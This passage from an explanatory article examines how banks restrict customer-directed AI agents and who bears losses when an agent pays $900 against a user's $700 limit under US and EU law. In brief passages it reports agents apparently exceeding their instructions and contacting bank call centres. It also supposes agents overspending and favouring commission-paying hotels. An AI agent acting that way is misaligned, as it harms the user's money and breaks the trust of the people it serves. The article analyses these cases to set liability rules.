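The August decision helped Perplexity more than its users. If Maya is the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now sue users. A rental site would probably close Maya's account rather than sue her, and she would lose her 98 good ratings.

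### Banks that block agents

Muse's launch also worried banks, whose customers could give Muse their passwords and ask it to manage their money. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes what four companies did in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* covers two more.

| Company | Rule for outside agents | What it allows or plans |
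|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password | Reading balances through approved connections |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions | Limited reading through approved connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Building connections that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | No general block; the customer bears the risk | Any use, though the bank may end it at any time |
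| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | Not reported |
| Bank of America | Restricts access to consumer deposits | Wants a human to authorise money leaving an account |

Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters on 22 October that major banks were blocking agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Axios had reported that some agents seemed to exceed their instructions and some had even contacted banks' call centres. But Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and none of these reports confirmed that a customer had lost money. Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts a week. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said few people use agents for their finances.

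### User choice and the service's control

The banks have a good security argument against customers sharing passwords with agents, because a bank then can't tell the agent from the customer. Services also need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks. Goldman accepts this but expects site owners to claim more control than they need. If every site could forbid agents through its terms, people would have to check those terms before ordinary visits or risk a lawsuit.

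The argument for user choice is that Maya may already do these things herself, and the agent is only her tool. EFF, a digital rights group, told the Ninth Circuit that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. The court, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." This argument is weaker when an agent burdens a site in ways a person would not, such as by running thousands of searches an hour. A site could prevent that with a limit per human, like AgentKit's, and still admit agents.

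Both sides have money at stake. Perplexity wants its product to work in the largest shops, while Amazon sells advertising and wants shoppers to see it. Banks profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing. The National Law Review gives an average rate of about 0.1% for checking accounts, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. An agent that moved $10,000 of Maya's savings would raise her yearly interest from $10 to between $330 and $500. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' idle cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

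A bank mainly worried about security could give outside agents their own tokens with narrow limits, which would solve most of the problems of shared passwords. If it offered these tokens for reading balances but never for small transfers, even to its customers' other accounts, it would become more plausible that the bank was trying to keep their deposits. It would still have a legitimate concern about who pays for mistaken transfers.

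US law may soon settle part of this. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that a customer had authorised, but a court stopped the bureau from enforcing it. The bureau is reconsidering whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's representative. Its decision on representatives could determine whether Maya's agent has a right to read her balance.

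The EU already gives customers a stronger right. Under its second Payment Services Directive, a bank generally has to accept payment orders sent through a licensed payment initiation company, unless it has evidence of a fraud or security problem. An agent supplier could use this right to move money as well as read data, but only if it or a partner held such a licence; having Maya's password would not be enough.

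### One disputed payment of $900

Suppose Maya tells her agent to spend at most $700 on a hotel, and it pays $900 for a non-refundable room. The hotel provides the room as advertised. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, whether she can recover her money depends partly on how the agent paid.

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, applies if the agent logged in to Maya's bank account and made a transfer. It presumes that a transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even when the agent does something she didn't intend. Maya would therefore lose the $900. She could protect herself against later transfers by telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission. If a thief had instead stolen her debit card and she had reported it within two business days, she would have lost at most $50.

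Chase and Wells Fargo have written similar rules into their contracts. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised. From January 2027, Chase's terms will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. These terms probably change little for the $900 transfer, since Regulation E already favours the bank. They can't make Maya liable for a transfer by a thief who stole her password, because federal law doesn't let consumers sign away their Regulation E rights.

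If the agent used a credit card, the charge is authorised under Regulation Z if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority arises when a person's own conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone may act for her, even if she has privately set a limit. Maya's agent had actual authority to spend only $700. But she gave it a working card and sent it to book hotels, and the hotel had no way of knowing about her limit, so the charge would arguably count as authorised.

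With a credit card, she could also dispute the charge under Regulation Z, which covers purchases that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That wouldn't help much here, since the hotel provided what it had agreed to. If the room had lacked the kitchen shown in the listing, the card issuer might have returned her money, and the hotel would in practice have borne the loss. The alert warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice have a reason to describe it as a failed delivery. Payment processors can penalize merchants with many such disputes or stop serving them.

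If the agent instead works for Maya's small business and pays the hotel from the business's bank account, the payment falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly identical form. The bank and the business can agree in advance on a reasonable security procedure, such as a code from a particular device. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the business is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorised it. Maya's business would almost certainly have to cover the $900.

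Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank, and a record that someone used her credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove she did. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Maya could argue that she never consented to $900. The bank might reply that sharing her password was grossly negligent. If it was, she could bear the whole loss.

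Often the argument wouldn't arise, because the EU requires a security check tied to the amount and the recipient for most online payments. If Maya had approved €900 for that hotel in her banking app, she would have authorised the payment, whatever she had told the agent earlier. The European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on replacement rules in November 2025. Those rules would also make banks refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, but that refund wouldn't cover an agent's poor choice.

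### Claims against the agent's supplier

Maya may have a better claim against the company that supplied the agent, since the agent ignored her limit. No US payment law settles this kind of dispute, so courts would apply general principles to what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Her stated limit of $700 makes her case fairly strong.

Conditions the user never stated are harder to deal with. In an example from the Mondaq alert, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use. A supplier could avoid many such disputes by making users review every seller's terms before each purchase, but few people would then want the product.

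Visa's rules should at least produce better evidence. A company that offers payment agents has to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep detailed records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. When it announced its Agent Pay programme in 2025, it said agents would have to register and pass verification before they could pay. Following a network's rules will probably protect a company from that network's fines, but customers can still sue.

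A signed mandate, such as those in Google's AP2, can settle a dispute over a limit if it includes that limit. If Maya signed a mandate for at most $700 and a payment company approved $900, her signature and the payment record would prove that the company should have refused. But if she signed a mandate for up to $1,000 and mentioned the $700 only in conversation, the same kind of evidence would help the supplier. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly, acted in her interest, or was free of outside incentives. The mandate would show only that the flight with the hour-long connection met the conditions Maya had thought to write down.

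### Proposals for dividing the loss

Wagman wants the industry to settle in advance who pays, and suggests asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The answer would differ from one mistake to another:

| What went wrong | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| Maya didn't mention that she needs a lift | Maya | Including it in her request |
| The agent overlooked her $700 limit | The agent's supplier | Enforcing the limit outside the model |
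| The hotel's page left out a compulsory fee | The hotel | Showing the full price |
| A charge exceeded a signed limit | The payment company | Comparing the charge with the mandate |

Let L be the loss from a mistake, and Δp the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of it. The precaution is worth its cost c if

c < Δp × L.

Suppose 2% of bookings go wrong and each costs $900, for an expected loss of $18 per booking. The supplier could have the agent confirm the main details, which costs $0.50 per booking and lowers the risk to 0.5%. That cuts the expected loss by $13.50, for a net gain of $13. Maya could read all the terms herself, which takes $10 worth of her time and lowers the risk to 0.2%. That cuts the expected loss by $16.20, for a net gain of only $6.20. Making the supplier pay for these mistakes would give it a reason to add the cheaper check.

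When the card industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could place the loss on any company that failed to check a signed mandate.

That would work well for limits a program can check. For errors of judgement, someone first has to establish whether Maya was unclear or the agent misread her, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. A rule could make the supplier pay unless its records show that the agent followed her instructions. But suppliers would have a reason to keep long records of their customers' private conversations, and some customers would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted. Leaving the first $50 of each loss with the customer would discourage small claims of that kind.

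Wagman argues that clear rules would also make insurance possible, because an insurer can set a price only once it knows whose loss it is covering. In the example, insurance would cost at least $18 per booking without the supplier's check and $4.50 with it. A supplier with a good record should pay less, so premiums could reward careful work even if customers never compared suppliers. But one faulty update to a widely used model could cause 100,000 bad bookings at $900 each, or $90 million in claims at once, so an insurer would have to charge extra for that risk or cap what it pays.

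Neither liability nor insurance deals with an agent that serves someone else's interests without causing an obvious loss. Suppose one hotel pays the agent's supplier a $40 commission and an equally suitable, cheaper hotel pays $5. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers. Suppliers would have to disclose paid influence, meet enforceable standards for whose interests the agent serves, and let others verify that it followed the user's mandate. With disclosure alone, Maya would learn about the $40 but would still have to find the cheaper hotel herself. An independent tester could send the agent the same request with different commissions on offer and see whether its choice changed.

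Wagman founded an AI company, Integria AI, and may benefit from stricter standards, but her warning about private rule-making applies to everyone involved. She expects companies to agree readily on identity and payment formats, which benefit them all, but not on liability, because each wants someone else to bear the loss. Chase and Wells Fargo have already put much of the liability on their customers. Large merchants can use their contracts to pass it to the agent's supplier, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Both have an interest in leaving part of the loss with merchants or with customers like Maya.
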